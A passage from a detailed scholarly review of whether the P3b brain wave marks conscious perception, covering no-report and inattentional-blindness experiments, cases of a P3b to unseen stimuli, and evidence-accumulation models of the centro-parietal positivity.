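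But passive pulses still produced a P3b at both strengths. Giorgi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the P3b is a marker of task relevance and not a correlate of awareness. Their data don't establish this, because a wave that follows every felt pulse, and grows when people count the pulses, could be both necessary for awareness and sensitive to relevance. The experiment did not compare felt pulses with unfelt ones, so it cannot separate these possibilities. Giorgi and colleagues also suggest that the passive P3b may occur when information becomes available to a wider network of cortical areas, which is close to what workspace theorists say about it.

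The evidence that conscious perception can occur without a P3b therefore comes mostly from vision. The P3b evoked by touch may be a different wave with similar timing and scalp position, or a pulse at the wrist may be harder to ignore than a shape behind moving dots.

### What remained, and whether it is attention

In the visual experiments, the VAN accompanied awareness more consistently than any other wave. Schlossmacher and colleagues follow earlier researchers in taking it as an index of phenomenal consciousness. They suggest that it arises when visual areas at the back and side of the brain exchange signals, but acknowledge that nobody has established its source. If they are right, seeing something would depend on processing within the visual system at about 200 ms, before any broadcast to the rest of the brain.

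Alternatively, the VAN may reflect attention. Pitts and colleagues take this possibility seriously, even though they consider the VAN the best candidate for a marker of awareness, because nearly every method of changing awareness also changes attention. Inattentional blindness experiments do so by design, and people are more likely to see a faint stimulus when they happen to be attending. The VAN might therefore reflect attention to a whole object, rather than to a place or a colour, and people may need this kind of attention to see the object.

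The behavioural results of Schlossmacher and colleagues show that attention and awareness are hard to separate. In phase A, people who noticed the shapes took 890 ms on average to respond to a dimming dot, compared with 771 ms for those who did not. Either the shapes distracted the people who saw them, or the people who missed them were concentrating harder on the dots. In both cases the groups differed in attention as well as awareness, so the larger visual awareness negativity (VAN) in the people who noticed the shapes could reflect either.

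Relevance also roughly doubled the VAN for shapes in the masking experiment by Pitts and colleagues. If participants saw the squares equally well in both conditions, a pure marker of awareness should not have changed so much. Pitts and colleagues offer three explanations that would save it:

- Participants may have missed some irrelevant stimuli.
- They may have noticed irrelevant stimuli at more variable moments, which flattens the average wave.
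- Another negative wave, which is known to reflect attention to relevant features, may have overlapped with the VAN.

They think the first unlikely for the colours, because nobody in another of their experiments failed to notice similar red lines.

Touch has a counterpart to the VAN, at roughly 140 ms. Giorgi and colleagues found that this response was larger when people counted the pulses than when they passively felt them, but only for the weaker pulses. They propose that attention boosts the response only when a stimulus is hard to detect. That could explain why some studies find an effect of attention and others do not. However, it does not explain the VAN results for the masked squares, which were easy to see and still produced a larger VAN when they were relevant to the task.

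If the VAN turns out to reflect attention, there may be no known ERP marker of visual awareness. Pitts and colleagues accept this possibility and note that ERPs capture only some of what neurons do. This would not weaken the case against the P3b, which depends on people seeing stimuli without producing a P3b, not on finding another wave to replace it.

### Seen, but less clearly

Attention can change how things look, including their apparent contrast. So the P3b may have disappeared in no-report conditions because people saw the stimuli less clearly. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, tested this with a procedure modelled on Cohen and colleagues'. Participants saw a striped patch for 33 ms on half the trials. In the no-report condition they counted green rings that sometimes appeared, and in the report condition they said which way the stripes tilted.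 After each condition they adjusted the contrast of another patch until it matched what they had seen.

The patches always had a contrast of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants set the matching patch to 0.57 on average after the report condition, but only to 0.33 after the no-report condition. Another group did the report condition twice and gave similar settings both times, so practice did not explain the difference. The suspicion was therefore justified, at least for how people remembered the patches.

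To test whether the lower apparent contrast could explain the missing P3b, Chen and colleagues recorded EEG from another group, with 20 usable participants. They added a condition in which people reported on patches whose real contrast was only 0.3. Participants remembered these patches as having a contrast of 0.39, compared with 0.60 for the stronger patches. The P3b was clearly present in both report conditions, and the lower contrast did not measurably reduce it (*p* = 0.81). It was again absent in the no-report condition.

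This is a good answer to the claim that fainter experiences produce smaller P3bs, but workspace theory never made that claim. According to the theory, a stimulus that crosses the threshold triggers full ignition, so the P3b should level off for stimuli clearly above it. Participants in the low-contrast condition were correct on 96 percent of trials, which suggests that the patches were well above threshold. Inattention may still have pushed some of the irrelevant patches below the threshold, so that people did not see them at all. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that people may simply forget the contrast of unattended patches faster, and that weak attention may affect perception differently from weak contrast.

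The masking experiment by Pitts and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many stimuli people would have had to miss. Suppose that people saw a fraction *q* of the irrelevant stimuli, that a seen stimulus produced the same waves whether or not it was relevant, and that an unseen one produced none. Both waves would then be *q* times as large in the irrelevant condition as in the relevant one. For the colours, the P3b gives *q* = 0.21 and the VAN gives *q* = 0.62, so missed stimuli alone cannot explain both reductions. If relevance also enlarges the VAN directly, the true *q* is above 0.62 and people missed even fewer stimuli. Missed stimuli may explain part of the drop in the P3b, but relevance must explain much of the rest.

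Pitts and colleagues suggest checking more directly by occasionally stopping the experiment just after an irrelevant stimulus and asking participants what they just saw. The interruptions would have to be rare, because participants who expect them will start to treat the stimuli as relevant.

People in phase 1 of the inattentional-blindness experiments may also have seen the shapes and then forgotten them. In that case, people were aware in both of the conditions the researchers compared, and the P3b would not be expected to differ. Schlossmacher and colleagues reply that people who could not recognise the shapes also lacked the VAN, and that another study traced such failures to perception rather than memory. Forgetting would also do little to defend the P3b as a marker of conscious access, because the P3b was still missing in phase 2, when people knew about the shapes and said they saw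 them.

### Thinking without reporting

Ned Block has objected that removing the need to report a stimulus does not stop people from thinking about it. People who see a face may still recognise it, wonder why it is there or silently note that they saw it. Stockart and colleagues likewise say in their review that no-report studies separate experience from outward reports but not from private judgements.

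Block's objection seriously challenges the conclusion that brain activity which persists without a report reflects experience alone, because silent thought might be sustaining that activity. But the objection does not help defenders of the P3b. If participants were still thinking about the irrelevant stimuli, they had more of the processing that critics associate with the P3b, yet the visual studies found little or no P3b.

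Researchers can discourage silent thought by keeping participants busy, as the counting and dot-watching tasks did. But a more demanding task also takes attention away from the irrelevant stimuli and makes it less certain that people saw them. No experiment described here avoids both problems.

### A wave too small or too scattered to find

*Should a few null findings falsify prefrontal theories of conscious perception?*, a 2017 paper by Odegaard, Knight and Lau, raises a wider objection to relying on null findings. Scalp recordings may miss activity that is weak, that starts at a different moment on each trial, or that involves different neurons in different people.

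Variable timing is the easiest of these to estimate. Imagine a bell-shaped wave with a width (standard deviation) of *w* ms on each trial, and let its timing vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of *s* ms. The peak of the average wave then shrinks to

*w* / √(*w*² + *s*²)

of its height on single trials. To reduce a wave to 21 percent, as with the irrelevant red lines, *s* would have to be almost five times *w*. A wave with *w* = 50 ms lasts about 200 ms in all, so its timing would have to vary with a standard deviation of about 235 ms, which would spread the waves over the better part of a second. That seems implausible for a bright, isolated stimulus, although some variation in timing probably contributed.

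The fMRI part of the study that used the eyes to judge awareness gives a better reason for caution. Three seconds after the face, seen faces produced more activity than unseen ones in frontal and parietal areas, both with and without a report. Six seconds after the face, most of these increases persisted only when participants had to report. Cohen et al. (2024) list both frontoparietal activation and the P3b among the proposed signatures that disappear in no-report paradigms, but in this study some frontoparietal activation remained without a report, although the P3 depended on one.

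The meaning of this activity is uncertain. Much of it also appeared when the researchers applied the same eye-based sorting to periods with no face on the screen, so part of it is probably related to general alertness. A large network remained after they removed the signals associated with pupil size, blinks and small eye movements. The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have thought about the faces. fMRI is also too slow to show whether the frontal activity occurred during the VAN, during the P3b or later. The activity does show, however, that a missing P3b is poor evidence that the frontal and parietal cortex are inactive.

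### A brief stay in the workspace

Workspace theorists can answer with Dehaene's distinction between minimal access and prolonged conscious processing. An irrelevant shape would ignite the workspace only briefly, whereas a relevant one would remain in it while the person compares the shape with the target and decides whether to respond. On this view, the large P3b in phase 3 mostly reflects the prolonged processing. The fMRI results fit this fairly well, since frontal and parietal activity was brief when people made no report and lasted longer when they did.

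On this reply, the wave would also be harder to find. If a brief ignition is only 20 ms wide, variation in timing with a standard deviation of just under 100 ms is enough to shrink the averaged wave to about a fifth of its height, so averaged scalp recordings could easily miss it. But accepting the reply means giving up the original claim. The large P3b on which the case rested would mark extended use of a stimulus, and nobody has yet isolated the wave that would mark access. Workspace theorists would also have to say how brief an ignition can be and still make something conscious, because otherwise no missing wave could count against the theory.

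Workspace theorists could instead say that the irrelevant shapes were preconscious most of the time, meaning visible but unattended. People who said afterwards that they had seen the shapes might have been remembering the few occasions when their attention wandered to them. Pitts and colleagues reject this, arguing that participants had conscious access because they could easily have described the shape if asked at that moment. But the question itself might bring the shape into the workspace, so being able to report it if asked doesn't show that it was already there. Schlossmacher and colleagues allow that the P3 may index the workspace as a form of access consciousness, while the VAN goes with experience. That would keep the P3b as a marker of access, but it would require accepting experience without access, which Dehaene and Naccache deny.

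The blink experiment by Dellert and colleagues is the hardest case for this second reply. Its participants were asked about the target on every trial and said that they had seen it, so a workspace theorist can hardly call it preconscious. Either seen and unseen targets both produced a P3b, which would make the P3b a poor guide to what a person has seen, or access can occur without a P3b that scalp averages can detect.

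## A P3b to stimuli people say they did not see

The experiments with irrelevant stimuli suggest that people can see something without producing a P3b. The wave could still be sufficient for awareness, in which case a P3b would prove that the person had seen or heard something. Pitts and colleagues held this view after their inattentional-blindness experiments. Whether it is right matters in hospitals, where clinicians look for late brain responses in patients who cannot communicate.

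A P3b can be a reliable sign of awareness even if it rarely follows stimuli people are aware of, but it must almost never follow stimuli they are unaware of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people are aware of one stimulus in ten, and that a P3b follows 20 percent of those stimuli and none of the others. Every P3b then indicates awareness. If a P3b also follows 2 percent of the stimuli people are unaware of, the probability that a P3b indicates awareness falls to 53 percent.

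A few secure cases of a P3b without awareness would therefore seriously weaken the claim that the P3b is a marker of conscious access. A secure case requires evidence that the person was unaware of the stimulus and that the wave was a P3b. Each of the three best-known candidates falls short on at least one of these requirements.

### Faint letters in epilepsy patients

Brázdil and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of Subthreshold Target Stimuli on Event-Related Potentials*, used an oddball task with visible and "subliminal" targets. Before the experiment, they measured the point at which each participant could no longer consciously tell the targets from the frequent stimuli. Visible targets produced the usual P3 over the parietal scalp. Subliminal targets produced a similar positive wave over the central and parietal scalp, but its latency differed from that of the usual P3 by about 100 ms. Subliminal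 frequent stimuli produced no such wave.

In *Intracerebral Event-related Potentials to Subthreshold Target Stimuli*, Brázdil, Rektor and colleagues (2001) then looked for the wave using electrodes in the frontal and temporal lobes of 13 epilepsy patients. Flynn, Liasis and colleagues (2016) describe the procedure in *Visual mismatch negativity to masked stimuli presented at very brief presentation rates*. The target was a yellow X among yellow Os, and the researchers adjusted the contrast until each patient could no longer distinguish the letters. At first, the letters appeared for 200 ms and patients pressed a button for each X. The researchers then mixed in letters that lasted only 10 ms. The brief Xs still produced a P3, but it was smaller and peaked at 258 ms instead of 391 ms.

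The early peak is a reason to doubt that this was a P3b. In ordinary oddball tasks, the P3b comes later when targets are hard to tell apart, but this peak came 133 ms earlier for letters that patients could not tell apart. The patients also had no electrodes in parietal cortex, over which the P3b is largest. The evidence that they were unaware of the letters came from a threshold set beforehand, and patients who feel unable to distinguish two letters may still do better than chance if they have to guess.

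The wave's locations fit workspace theory fairly well. The brief Xs produced a P3 in and around both hippocampi and in parts of the left frontal and temporal lobes, but not in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on either side. Brázdil and colleagues concluded that conscious perception depends on a large network that includes prefrontal cortex. Stockart and colleagues, whose review Brázdil co-wrote, describe the subliminal P3 as shorter and less widespread than the ordinary one. Still, the result shows that a late positive wave in a few places is weak evidence of awareness.

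### Rare words that participants could not detect

In *P3b, consciousness, and complex unconscious processing*, Silverstein, Snodgrass and colleagues (2015) tested awareness more strictly. On each trial, participants viewed a masked word, LEFT or RIGHT. One word appeared on 80 percent of trials and the other on 20 percent, and the rare word differed between participants. Participants only had to pay attention, and the researchers told them that each sequence contained a hidden word that would affect their brain waves only if they stayed attentive. Participants reported seeing no words and performed at chance in a detection test after the experiment.

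The rare word still produced a P3b, followed by a sustained slow wave. Each word was the rare one for some participants, so the words' appearance cannot easily explain the difference. The brain must have distinguished the words and tracked how often each occurred. Silverstein and colleagues concluded that complex processing can happen unconsciously and that the P3b is not a neural correlate of consciousness.

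Bernat, Shevrin and Snodgrass had found a similar result in 2001 with the same two words, shown for 1 ms. Shevrin and Snodgrass also worked on the 2015 experiment, so it was not an independent replication.

### Naccache's reply

Naccache, Marti and three colleagues replied in *Why the P3b is still a plausible correlate of conscious access?* (2016). They questioned whether the wave was a P3b and suggested that participants might have been conscious of something other than the words. They did not argue that participants had seen the words.

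The wave might have been a P3a, which occurs even in unconscious patients, but the evidence favors a P3b. The effect was largest at the parietal electrode, as a P3b should be, and Silverstein and colleagues had separated the two waves with principal component analysis, which splits a recording into parts that vary independently. Some doubt remains because the waves overlap in time, so researchers need their position on the scalp to tell them apart, and the study used only three scalp electrodes, all on the midline.

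The doubts about noise are more serious. Naccache and colleagues point out that the effect looked little larger than the random fluctuations before the word appeared. Silverstein and colleagues also tested only time windows chosen in advance, so nobody could tell whether differences of similar size occurred at other times.

Naccache and colleagues also note that rare stimuli usually produce an earlier negative response, which seemed to be missing. Flynn and colleagues showed nine people rare and frequent shapes between masks. The rare shapes produced the early response at 14 ms, when people could see them, but not at 7 ms, when people could not report them. So the lack of an early response in the word experiment does not mean that the recording was faulty. But it makes the P3b more surprising, since the brain would have registered a word's rarity late with no visible sign of having registered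 it early.

Participants also never saw unmasked words, so the researchers could not compare the wave with an ordinary P3b from the same people. Naccache and colleagues say that a masked stimulus may briefly and partially activate the workspace, which could produce a small wave distinct from a large, sustained P3b. This is reasonable, but it weakens the P3b as proof of awareness, because only a wave above some threshold amplitude would then count.

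Finally, Naccache and colleagues argue that even if the P3b was real and the words were unseen, the P3b could reflect awareness of a word's after-effects. Participants knew that words were hidden in the display and were trying to sense them. An unseen LEFT might slightly prepare a movement to the left, and participants might notice an odd feeling or slight surprise when the rare word occurred. Naccache and colleagues cite an experiment by Desender and colleagues in which a masked stimulus sometimes conflicted with a visible one. Participants could sense how difficult a trial had been, and their judgements correlated with the P3 but not with an earlier wave.

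If this is right, a P3b could still serve as a state-level marker, showing that a person is conscious of something, but it would not show that the person is conscious of the stimulus that triggered it.

The detection test is a problem for this explanation, because participants who could feel the effect of a hidden word should have been able to use that feeling to detect words. They might still have failed if the feeling arose only when a word was rare and neither word was rare in the test. Naccache and colleagues offer no direct evidence that participants felt anything. In a rejoinder, *Unconscious P3b and complex unconscious processing*, Silverstein, Snodgrass and colleagues (2016) continued to call the wave an unconscious P3b.

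### A glimpse of red

The third candidate comes from the masking experiment by Pitts and colleagues. When participants were looking for red lines, sets of four red lines shown for 16 ms produced a P3b of 1.31 microvolts, although participants detected none of them in the later test. This wave is easier to identify than the one in the word experiment because the researchers used 96 electrodes and had visible red lines for comparison. It is unlikely to be noise, since the average across the 18 participants was almost four times its standard error.

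Participants may have seen the lines on some trials. The wave was 16 percent as large as the P3b to clearly visible red lines in the same task. The average would have been the same if participants had glimpsed the lines on 16 percent of trials, with a full P3b each time, and seen nothing on the rest. Pitts and colleagues suggest that the task could have missed such glimpses. Participants were asked to press a button for *three* red lines, so someone who noticed a flash of red but could not count the lines had no way to report it.

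Other results from the experiment fit this explanation. In a pilot study, six of 11 people detected 10 to 40 percent of the colours shown for 16 ms, and the average across all 11 was 14 percent. Shapes were much harder to glimpse, and unseen shapes produced no P3b. Unseen colours also produced no P3b when they were irrelevant, but the effect of glimpses would have been hard to detect there, since 16 percent of the small P3b to clearly visible irrelevant colours is only about 0.3 microvolts.

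However, the pilot included people whom the main experiment would have excluded for detecting brief colours. In the main experiment, nobody pressed the button for a 16 ms target during the recording, even though someone who kept glimpsing red might sometimes have guessed that there were three lines.

### How a test can miss what people saw

The test after the recording included 30 brief colours. If a person sees a fraction *p* of them and reports every one, the probability of reporting none is

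(1 − *p*)³⁰

The probability of passing the test is 55 percent for someone who sees 2 percent of the colours, and 21 percent for someone who sees 5 percent. People who occasionally see the stimuli will therefore often pass a test of this length. But for someone who sees 16 percent, the probability is about half of one percent. If people reported every glimpse, too few trials cannot explain the P3b in this experiment.

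People may say they did not see a stimulus because they are cautious about what they report. Signal detection theory treats each report as a decision about whether an internal impression is strong enough to count as seeing. Suppose random patterns produce impressions of redness that vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and brief red lines raise the average to 1. A person who reports every impression above 0.5 will report 69 percent of the red lines and 31 percent of the random patterns. A cautious person who reports only impressions above 3 will report 2.3 percent of the red lines and almost none of the random patterns. The cautious person has a 50 percent chance of reporting none of 30 red lines, even though the lines produce the same impressions in both people.

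Pitts and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants to respond even if they caught only a glimpse. But nobody in the test responded to a random pattern, which suggests that participants remained cautious. In the pilot, the three people who responded to random patterns all detected some brief colours too. Participants may also have seen the colours better during the relevant part of the recording, when they looked only for colours, than in the test, when they had to watch for colours and shapes together.

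A forced choice avoids the problem of caution. If participants had to say which of two patterns contained red lines, both people in the example would be right 76 percent of the time. An unconscious process might still have guided their choices, without them consciously seeing red. However, in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (2015), Peters and Lau measured confidence in a way that caution could not distort and found no evidence of such unconscious perception. They conclude that people who can discriminate a masked stimulus better than chance are probably conscious of it.

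By this standard, the word experiment has the best evidence that its stimuli were unseen, because participants detected them no better than chance. The colour experiment did not include a forced choice. The small P3 that Del Cul and colleagues found after unseen digits could also come partly from digits that people glimpsed but rated as unseen.

Some studies have found no P3 to unseen stimuli. *Robust Single Trial Identification of Conscious Percepts Triggered by Sensory Events* (2014) found that brain activity at the time of the P300 was related to conscious detection on individual trials. *Breaching Subjects' Thoughts Privacy* (2021) shortened images from 500 to 10 ms and found no P300 to subliminal ones. The second result is weak evidence because the study had only ten participants, and even visible images produced a P300 only a little over half the time.

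### What a replication would need

The word experiment remains the strongest challenge to the claim that a P3b proves awareness. Naccache and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that its effect is reliable, but those reasons do not fully account for the result. Another laboratory should repeat the experiment with electrodes over the whole scalp, an analysis fixed in advance, visible words for comparison and a long forced-choice test. With 40 trials, someone whose true accuracy is 60 percent will often appear to be guessing. With 400 trials, the standard error falls to 2.5 percentage points, so even 55 percent accuracy could usually be distinguished from guessing.

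The researchers could test whether participants noticed an after-effect by asking after each trial whether anything had felt surprising. If the P3b appeared only when participants said yes, Naccache and colleagues would probably be right. If it appeared when participants felt no surprise and could not detect the words, it would not be sufficient for any awareness the experiment could measure.

For the colours, Pitts and colleagues recommend having participants report any hint of red during the recording. Asking does little harm because the colours were already relevant to the task. Analysing single trials could also help distinguish glimpses from unconscious processing, since glimpses should produce a large P3b on a few trials, whereas unconscious processing could produce a small one on every trial. With background activity of 10 microvolts, however, glimpses would raise the standard deviation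 across trials only to about 10.4 microvolts. The original experiment recorded roughly 2,700 usable trials with brief, relevant colours, which might be just enough to detect the difference.

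## The P3b as a signal of accumulating evidence for a decision

The P3b is usually large when people have to judge a stimulus and small or absent when they don't. The main alternative to the workspace theorists' interpretation is that the wave tracks the judgement itself. On this account, the brain adds up evidence for an answer until it has enough, and the P3b is the running total measured at the scalp.

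Researchers had linked the wave to decisions since the 1960s but disagreed about whether it came before or after the decision. The most influential theories placed it after. According to the accumulation account, the wave reflects the process of making the decision.

### A noisy sum that stops at a bound

Psychologists model a simple decision as a total, *x*, that starts at zero and changes in small steps of time:

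*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *v*Δ*t* + *s*√Δ*t* · ε

The drift *v* is the average rate at which evidence arrives, and it is higher for stronger stimuli. The number ε is random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and *s* sets how much noise it adds at each step. The person decides when *x* reaches a bound *a*, which would take *a*/*v* seconds without noise.

Suppose the bound is 1. With a drift of 2 per second, the total reaches the bound in 0.5 seconds. With a drift of 0.5 per second, it has reached only half the bound at a deadline of one second. If people report seeing a stimulus only when the total reaches the bound, they will see the first stimulus and miss the second, and the wave will be twice as high for the first. This difference involves no ignition, because the total grew at a steady rate in both cases. A stimulus that calls for no decision produces no wave, because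 no total builds up.

Noise explains why people sometimes see and sometimes miss the same stimulus. If *s* is 0.5, the evidence reaches the bound within a second on about 5 percent of presentations when the drift is 0, 23 percent when it is 0.5, 59 percent when it is 1 and 99 percent when it is 2. An S-shaped visibility curve like the one Del Cul and colleagues found therefore does not require ignition. Whether the model also reproduces their S-shaped P3b depends on how quickly the drift grows as the mask is delayed.

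### Watching the total grow

Recordings in monkeys supported the model. In *Parsing a Cognitive Task* (2005), Mariano Sigman and Dehaene describe neurons in parietal and frontal cortex whose firing increases while an animal judges a stimulus. Their firing increases faster when the evidence is better, and the animal responds when the firing passes a threshold. Such a signal is hard to detect on the human scalp because a sudden stimulus produces a series of overlapping waves.

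O'Connell, Dockree and Kelly (2012) avoided this problem by using targets that emerged gradually. Nineteen participants watched a flickering ring and pressed a button when they were certain that its contrast was fading. The contrast occasionally fell from 65 to 35 percent over 1.6 seconds. Participants detected 98 percent of these fades, after 1.3 seconds on average, though response times varied widely. The averaged EEG showed a single wave over the central and parietal scalp, which the researchers called the centro-parietal positivity (CPP).

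Much like *x* in the model, the CPP rose until the button press and reached about the same height whether the response was fast or slow. The flicker also produced a rhythm in the visual cortex that weakened as the ring faded, which let the researchers estimate the incoming evidence. The accumulated change in this rhythm explained 85 percent of the variance in the CPP over time, while the rhythm's momentary strength explained 63 percent.

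Further versions of the task separated the CPP from seeing and from moving:

- When the researchers briefly reversed the fade, the CPP's rise faltered and responses came about 440 ms later. People in pilot sessions had not noticed the reversal.
- When participants silently counted the fades, the CPP still built up, but a signal of hand-movement preparation no longer did.
- A tone that faded in volume produced a similar CPP.
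- When participants watched for changes in a small central square instead, the fading ring produced no CPP, although the rhythm in the visual cortex still followed the fade.

The last result resembles the absence of the P3b in no-report experiments. But O'Connell and colleagues did not establish whether participants noticed the irrelevant fades, so the result is not a clear case of awareness without a P3b.

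Kelly and O'Connell (2013) later found, in *Internal and External Influences on the Rate of Sensory Evidence Accumulation*, that the CPP rose faster when moving dots gave stronger evidence about their direction. *Quantifying decision-making in dynamic, continuously evolving environments* tested a display that changed continuously and found that the CPP mainly followed the changes that mattered to the decision. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* found that the CPP also appeared when the correct action was to do nothing, so it doesn't simply prepare a response.

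Averaging could also have produced a smooth slope from sudden jumps that occurred at varying intervals before the button press. O'Connell and colleagues displayed their data trial by trial, but smoothed the display across groups of 50 trials, which could hide such jumps. An interruption in the evidence might simply delay a jump. So the 2012 results fit the accumulation model well but don't rule out ignition.

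### Is the CPP the P3b?

In the 2012 experiment, people with a large CPP also had a large P3b to sudden changes in the central square (*r* = 0.83). The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because differences in skull thickness, for example, would make both waves larger in some people than in others. The two waves also had similar positions on the scalp, and both peaked around the time of the response.

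*The classic P300 encodes a build-to-threshold decision variable* (Twomey, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the P3b in ordinary oddball tasks also behaves like a running total of evidence. Fourteen participants heard a series of 500 Hz tones and pressed a button for rare tones of 530, 590 or 680 Hz. The P3b rose more steeply for rare tones that were easier to distinguish from 500 Hz, but its height at the button press did not differ significantly across the three pitches. In a simpler task with 28 participants, the P3b rose more steeply on trials with faster responses and again reached a similar height regardless of response speed.

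When the researchers aligned the same trials on the stimulus instead of the response, the P3b looked smaller on slow trials. Slow responses varied more in their timing, so averaging flattened the wave. Most research on the P3b as a marker of consciousness aligns trials on the stimulus, so some of the amplitude differences between seen and unseen stimuli could be differences in timing.

The tone experiment also helps to separate deciding from perceiving. A 530 Hz tone is about as easy to hear as a 680 Hz one, so participants were presumably conscious of both. But it was harder to decide whether some tones were targets, and the P3b varied with that difficulty. A workspace theorist could reply that the relevant conscious content was "this tone is higher", which took longer to reach the workspace when the difference in pitch was small. This reply is coherent, but it makes gaining access to an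 answer very hard to distinguish from deciding on one.

The accumulation account can also explain why rare stimuli produce a larger P3b. O'Connell and colleagues suggest that expectations change the level at which accumulation starts. If the total starts at 0.7 for an expected stimulus and 0.1 for a rare one, it has to rise by 0.3 for the expected stimulus and 0.9 for the rare one to reach a bound of 1.

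Not all the evidence fits the accumulation account. Philiastides and colleagues (2014) asked people whether noisy images showed faces or cars, and found that the late signal was still higher at the response when the image was clearer. The signal may have reflected confidence as well as the decision, although the EEG filtering and short response deadline could also have affected its height. Giorgi and colleagues recorded a P3b when people passively felt pulses at the wrist, which is also hard to explain because those people had nothing to decide. Defenders of the account would have to say that people judge some stimuli spontaneously.

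### Could the build-up be an artefact?

In *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024) argue that the apparent accumulation may come from the way researchers average their data. A wave unrelated to the decision that always peaks 400 ms after the stimulus would peak 200 ms before a response made at 600 ms, but 600 ms before a response made at 1,000 ms. Averaging such trials aligned on the response can produce a slope that differs between fast and slow responses, much as an accumulating signal would.

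Frömer and colleagues recorded EEG while people chose between pairs of consumer goods. The CPP before the response was larger for faster choices, although accumulation should make it larger for slower ones. They then reanalysed four earlier datasets, three of them from perceptual decisions, with a method that separates the wave tied to the stimulus from the wave tied to the response. In this analysis, the signs of accumulation before the response disappeared.

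O'Connell, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2025) replied in *Regressing away common neural choice signals does not make them artifacts*. A real accumulating signal starts near the stimulus and ends near the response, so it lasts longer on slow trials than on fast ones. The method used by Frömer and colleagues does not model such a signal. When O'Connell and colleagues applied it to simulated data that contained only a real accumulating signal, the method assigned the early part to the stimulus and the late part to the response. Most of the genuine difference between fast and slow trials then vanished, as it had in the reanalysis.

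This is a convincing objection to the reanalysis, but it does not show that the original data contained accumulation. O'Connell and colleagues support that claim with evidence that overlapping waves cannot easily explain. The gradual fades, for instance, produced no sudden waves to overlap, and interrupting the evidence changed the CPP before people responded. After allowing for response time, the CPP's height also changes with time pressure in the way models of the bound predict, and its rate of rise correlates with confidence. No single result is decisive, but accumulation explains them all, and O'Connell and colleagues know of no other account that does.

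They also concede that the CPP did not track the choice between goods, and suggest that it tracked an earlier decision about what the goods were. This much narrower claim brings the CPP closer to what workspace theorists mean by conscious access, which has more to do with identifying what is in front of you than with choosing what to do about it.

### Following what people report seeing

If the CPP reflects the evidence as it registers in the brain, it should follow what people experience more closely than what is on the screen. *The EEG signature of sensory evidence accumulation during decision formation closely tracks subjective perceptual experience* (Tagliabue, Veniero and colleagues, 2019) tested this with patches slightly lighter or darker than their background. The patches appeared for 30 ms at three contrasts, which participants had detected about 25, 50 and 75 percent of the time.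 After a one-second wait, the 11 participants said whether the patch was lighter or darker, then rated their experience from "no experience" to "clear".

With contrasts balanced across ratings, the CPP grew with each step in rated clarity. The researchers then compared different contrasts while balancing the ratings, and the CPP did not differ significantly. Among trials where participants misjudged the brightness, the CPP was also larger when they reported a "brief glimpse" than when they reported "no experience".

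This result is weaker support for the P3b as a marker of awareness than it first seems, although Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that decisions and conscious experience are closely linked. Participants knew they would have to rate the clarity of every patch, so the CPP might have tracked the evidence for that rating. Clarity also tends to go with confidence, although participants were told to rate clarity regardless of how confident they were of being correct. With 11 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect of contrast.

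The CPP also appeared on trials with no patch, and was about as large as on trials where participants missed a real patch. Participants rated 88 percent of the no-patch trials as "no experience". Tagliabue and colleagues interpret this CPP as a search for evidence that usually falls short of the bound. If the CPP is the P3b, a small P3b can occur when no stimulus is present and the person reports seeing nothing. The small P3b to unseen digits might have a similar origin. The response to unseen rare words is harder to explain this way, because participants were presumably looking just as hard when the frequent word appeared.

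### Single neurons and a leaky total

In *Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring*, Pereira, Megevand and colleagues (2021) looked for the accumulation of evidence in individual human neurons. They applied faint vibrations to the right wrist of an epilepsy patient who had a grid of microelectrodes in the left posterior parietal cortex.

In the first session, the patient pressed a key when they felt a vibration, which happened on 41 percent of trials. Of 186 neurons, 81 responded differently to felt and missed vibrations. In 14 of these, how quickly firing increased was related to the response time, as expected of an accumulator. In another session, the patient waited at least a second, then said aloud whether there had been a vibration and how confident they were. Felt and missed vibrations still produced different activity, so the difference did not depend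 on pressing a key. It was largest when the patient was confident they had felt something.

In a third session the patient had no task and could daydream, yet 14 of 96 neurons still fired more as the vibration got stronger. Pereira and colleagues take this as evidence that accumulation contributes to awareness even without a report. That inference is shaky because nobody asked what the patient felt, and neurons could respond more to strong vibrations without accumulating evidence. The result does show that parietal cortex responds to task-irrelevant touch, which fits the finding that wrist pulses evoke a P3b during passive stimulation.

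Pereira and colleagues then recorded EEG from 18 healthy people and fitted a model in which the total leaks away:

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + [*v* − λ*x*(*t*)]Δ*t* + *s*√Δ*t* · ε

The leak, λ, prevents noise from building up while people wait for a stimulus that could come at any moment. It also creates a threshold for stimulus strength, because without noise the total levels off at *v*/λ. With a leak of 1 per second and a bound of 1, a steady drift of 2 brings the total to the bound in about 0.7 seconds, but a steady drift of 0.5 never does.

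In the model, a person feels the vibration if the total reaches the bound at any time, and confidence depends on how far the highest total was from the bound. For misses, a total that nearly reached the bound means low confidence that nothing was there. The model reproduced people's confidence ratings well for hits, misses and correct reports of no vibration, but less well for false alarms. Its fit to the EEG is weaker support for the model, because the researchers had used the EEG to set its parameters. The model contains no step for reporting, so the total could cross the bound, and the person could become aware of the vibration, without anyone asking about it.

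### Access as a kind of decision

Many workspace theorists can accept most of this. According to Pereira and colleagues, GNWT itself assumes that unconsciously accumulated evidence triggers the broadcast when it reaches a threshold. Michael Shadlen, whose recordings in monkeys helped to establish the accumulation model, has also treated conscious access as a kind of decision. In a 2017 experiment by Kang, Shadlen and colleagues, participants reported when they felt they had decided. According to Tagliabue and colleagues, the reported moment corresponded to the end of accumulation.

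On this combined view, accumulation and ignition are successive stages. When the total reaches the bound, accumulation stops in the simple model, whereas according to GNWT, activity then amplifies itself and spreads. If the P3b is the accumulating total, most of it comes before access and is a prerequisite of awareness. If it is the broadcast, it should begin only once the total reaches the bound. An average that blurs the moment of crossing cannot separate these possibilities, though recordings inside the brain might. In 2026, Lozito and colleagues linked slowly building frontal and parietal activity to the late scalp wave, but that activity could belong to either stage.

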